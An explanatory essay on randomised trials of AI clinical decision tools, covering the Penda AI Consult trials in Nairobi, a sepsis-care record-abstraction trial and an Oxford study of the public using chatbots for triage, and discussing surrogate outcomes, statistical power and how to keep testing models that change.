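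The Penda clinics then hosted one of the first randomised trials in the world to test whether generative AI improves patients' outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after their visit. They counted a treatment failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital or emergency care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Doctors who didn't know the patient's group confirmed each case.

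In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence*, Boussina, Allison and colleagues (2026) used a small Llama model in California to check the records of patients who had been treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model checked whether their care met SEP-1, a 63-step quality measure that affects what the government pays hospitals. Half of 66 emergency doctors received an email about each case soon after the patient left. The others heard only about the few cases in the hospital's official sample, three or four months later.

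| Trial | Care, with the model and without | Patients, with the model and without |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% against 4.3% not feeling better |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan each about 1.7 times as high | Treatment failure in 2.2% against 2.0%; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
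| Boussina and colleagues | 82.9% against 70.1% of cases met SEP-1 | No significant difference in deaths within 30 days or in intensive care |

Recorded care improved in all three trials, but no difference in patient outcomes was statistically significant. Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026, both of chatbots in primary care.

### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

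One possible reason is that the notes improved more than the care did. The physicians who rated errors at Penda saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller ones. If an officer had already asked how long a cough had lasted but wrote it down only after an alert, the raters would count one fewer error even though the patient's care had not changed. In California, most of the improvement came from one requirement, a large dose of intravenous fluid, which 1.7% of cases failed with the emails and 13.2% failed without them. A doctor can meet it by giving the fluid or by documenting a good reason to give less. Boussina and colleagues cite a systematic review that found no moderate or strong evidence linking SEP-1 compliance to survival. GRADE assessors would treat compliance as a surrogate outcome and lower the certainty rating for indirectness.

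Most patients in primary care get better whatever the clinician does. Korom and colleagues report that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, a 13% reduction, which implies that physicians found errors in about 55% of visits without it. Yet only 4.3% of the patients seen without the tool who answered a call eight days later weren't feeling better, so most of the errors can't have made much difference to how patients felt by then.

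The trial by Agweyu and colleagues was also too small to detect a modest benefit. They had planned for the tool to halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Their estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the usual formula is:

patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × design effect

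The trial used a design effect of 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would require about 16,200 patients per group, more than three times as many as the trial had. Simulations suggested that a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000 patients.

The direction of the result also depends on the analysis. Before adjustment, the odds of failure were slightly higher in the group with AI Consult (odds ratio 1.08). But the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with the busiest clinic contributing 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. After Agweyu and colleagues made their planned adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The adjustment is sensible, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment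 is less convincing than one that is visible in the raw figures.

Clinicians' earlier experience with the tool may have hidden part of any benefit. The trial began four days after the first Penda study ended, in the same network, so many of the same clinicians probably took part in both. During the first study, the share of visits in the AI group that triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, apparently because clinicians learned what the tool would flag. Any who then joined the control group would have kept that knowledge.

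OpenAI funded the first study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the second, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial itself.

A clinical officer interviewed for WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* says AI Consult helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A trial like this one could easily miss such a benefit, because a baby with an untreated defect may seem no worse after 14 days. But one story can't show how often the tool helps or misleads. A panel that reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate.

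The panel judged the clinicians more harshly, considering their decisions about whether to follow this advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. This casts doubt on the expectation that human review will make a model's output safe, although an officer with 11 minutes for a patient is in a worse position to appraise advice than the experts Wu and colleagues have in mind.

### When members of the public ask

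Clinical officers know which symptoms to write down, but members of the public may not. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led team (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,298 UK adults patient descriptions written by doctors. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers.

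When the researchers pasted the full descriptions into the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

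In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models' replies still included a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but about two-thirds of the suggested conditions were wrong, and people were poor at picking out the right ones.

The comparison with the models alone is a little unfair, because real patients don't have a doctor's description of their symptoms to paste in. The control group is a better standard, and participants who used the models didn't outperform it. The participants weren't ill, so the study measured their decisions and not their health. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but developers would need to test them with real people to find out. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patients,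 and these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. However, their results didn't predict which descriptions real people would find difficult.

Wu and colleagues hope that doctors and models will work like "centaur" chess teams, in which a person and a program together beat either one alone. In this study, the team did worse than the model alone. Doctors have more to contribute than the public, but whether a team does better than the model still has to be tested for each group of users.

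Based on this research, the physician Sumant Ranji advises patients not to use public chatbots for diagnosis or for deciding how urgently they need care (*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*). His advice seems right for the models tested, but people who follow it may still decide badly, because most participants in every group chose the wrong level of care.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a test of whether a model with a structured procedure helps people prepare for an appointment better than a chatbot with minimal instructions. In this less ambitious use, a clinician still makes the diagnosis, so less depends on the patient choosing correctly from the model's suggestions.

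### Where the comparison with drugs fails

An aspirin tablet made today contains the same molecule as one from a trial in the 1980s, but a language model may be superseded before its trial is published. Agweyu and colleagues tested a May 2025 release of GPT-4o and published the result almost a year after the last patient enrolled. They call it a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini by the time the first Penda paper came out, and Penda designed AI Consult so that it could easily swap one model for another. Researchers often limit their conclusions because models change. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, which compares ChatGPT with intensive care specialists, restricts its findings to the one model tested.

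A newer model could notice more problems and still help less, because it might set off more red alerts. Penda had to tune its alerts by hand because clinicians began to ignore them when there were too many.

Answers also vary with wording and from run to run, while every tablet in a packet contains the same dose. In the Oxford study, two people sent GPT-4o or one of the other models very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. When Qi and Pan asked ChatGPT five times for the key trials of a cancer treatment, it named one trial every time and another only twice. Boussina and colleagues ran their model three times on each record and took the majority answer. If each run is right with probability *p* and the errors are independent, then:

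probability that the majority is right = 3p² − 2p³

When *p* is 90%, this gives 97.2%. It doesn't help when the model makes the same error every time, or when a patient leaves out a symptom.

A drug has a short list of approved uses, while people can ask a chatbot anything. Clinicians using GPT-4o in Nairobi made fewer errors, but members of the public using GPT-4o in Britain were worse at naming conditions than people without it. Asking whether GPT-4o works therefore requires specifying the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (PICO), just as it does for the cholera vaccine. In the Nairobi trial, the intervention was AI Consult, including its prompt, alerts and training, so the result doesn't carry over to a patient using the same model at home. London's own condition, that a system should be used only for tasks on which it has proved reliable, would rule out most of what people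 ask a general chatbot.

An average benefit doesn't show that a given answer is right. Suppose a model helps 30 of every 1,000 patients and harms 10. A large enough trial would show a net benefit of 20, and the hospital might be right to use the model, but 10 patients would still get harmful advice. Drugs have the same problem, but a doctor usually can't tell beforehand which patients a drug will harm. If a model recommends ten times the normal dose, the doctor can catch the error by looking up the dose before prescribing it. Doctors therefore still have reason to check a model's recommendations after a successful trial.

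### Trials that keep up with the model

Trials of a whole service partly address this objection. Wu and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the complete process, including the steps people carry out, not just the model's output. A hospital could likewise test "AI Consult as Penda runs it" and treat the model as one replaceable part. Medicine already tests surgery and psychotherapy this way, and both vary from one practitioner to the next.

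Between trials, someone has to notice when the service gets worse. Qi and Pan recommend monitoring each model for drift from an agreed standard and keeping a log of the evidence it used. User reports alone are unlikely to be enough. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that 1,028 people at a European hospital used for 14,910 conversations over five months. Users gave more feedback during the one-month pilot with 28 physicians than they did once the assistant became routine. Yuksel concludes that hospitals need automated monitoring as well.

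Penda's software has a "shadow mode" that is useful for retesting after an update. The model analyses a real visit, and the system records its alerts without showing them to the clinician. Penda could run a new model this way alongside the old one for a week and have physicians compare the alerts, with no risk to patients.

Drug regulators accept similar substitute measures. For example, they licensed the newer cholera vaccines based on immune responses. A substitute works only if it predicts what happens to patients, and nobody has yet found such a measure for language models. Medical exam scores didn't predict how people would fare with the models in the Oxford study, and better notes at Penda didn't lead to a clear fall in treatment failures. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off in which measures that are easy to attribute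 to the model tend to matter less to patients than deaths do.

The solution to this is to keep randomising. Penda could give each new version of the model to a random half of its clinicians and keep the old one for the rest. The first Penda study included 40,745 visits over 79 days, about 516 a day. At that rate, a trial of 100,000 visits would take a little over six months, soon enough to be useful if Penda kept the same model for a year. The trial would also need much better follow-up, since only 38.5% of patients in the first study answered the routine call.
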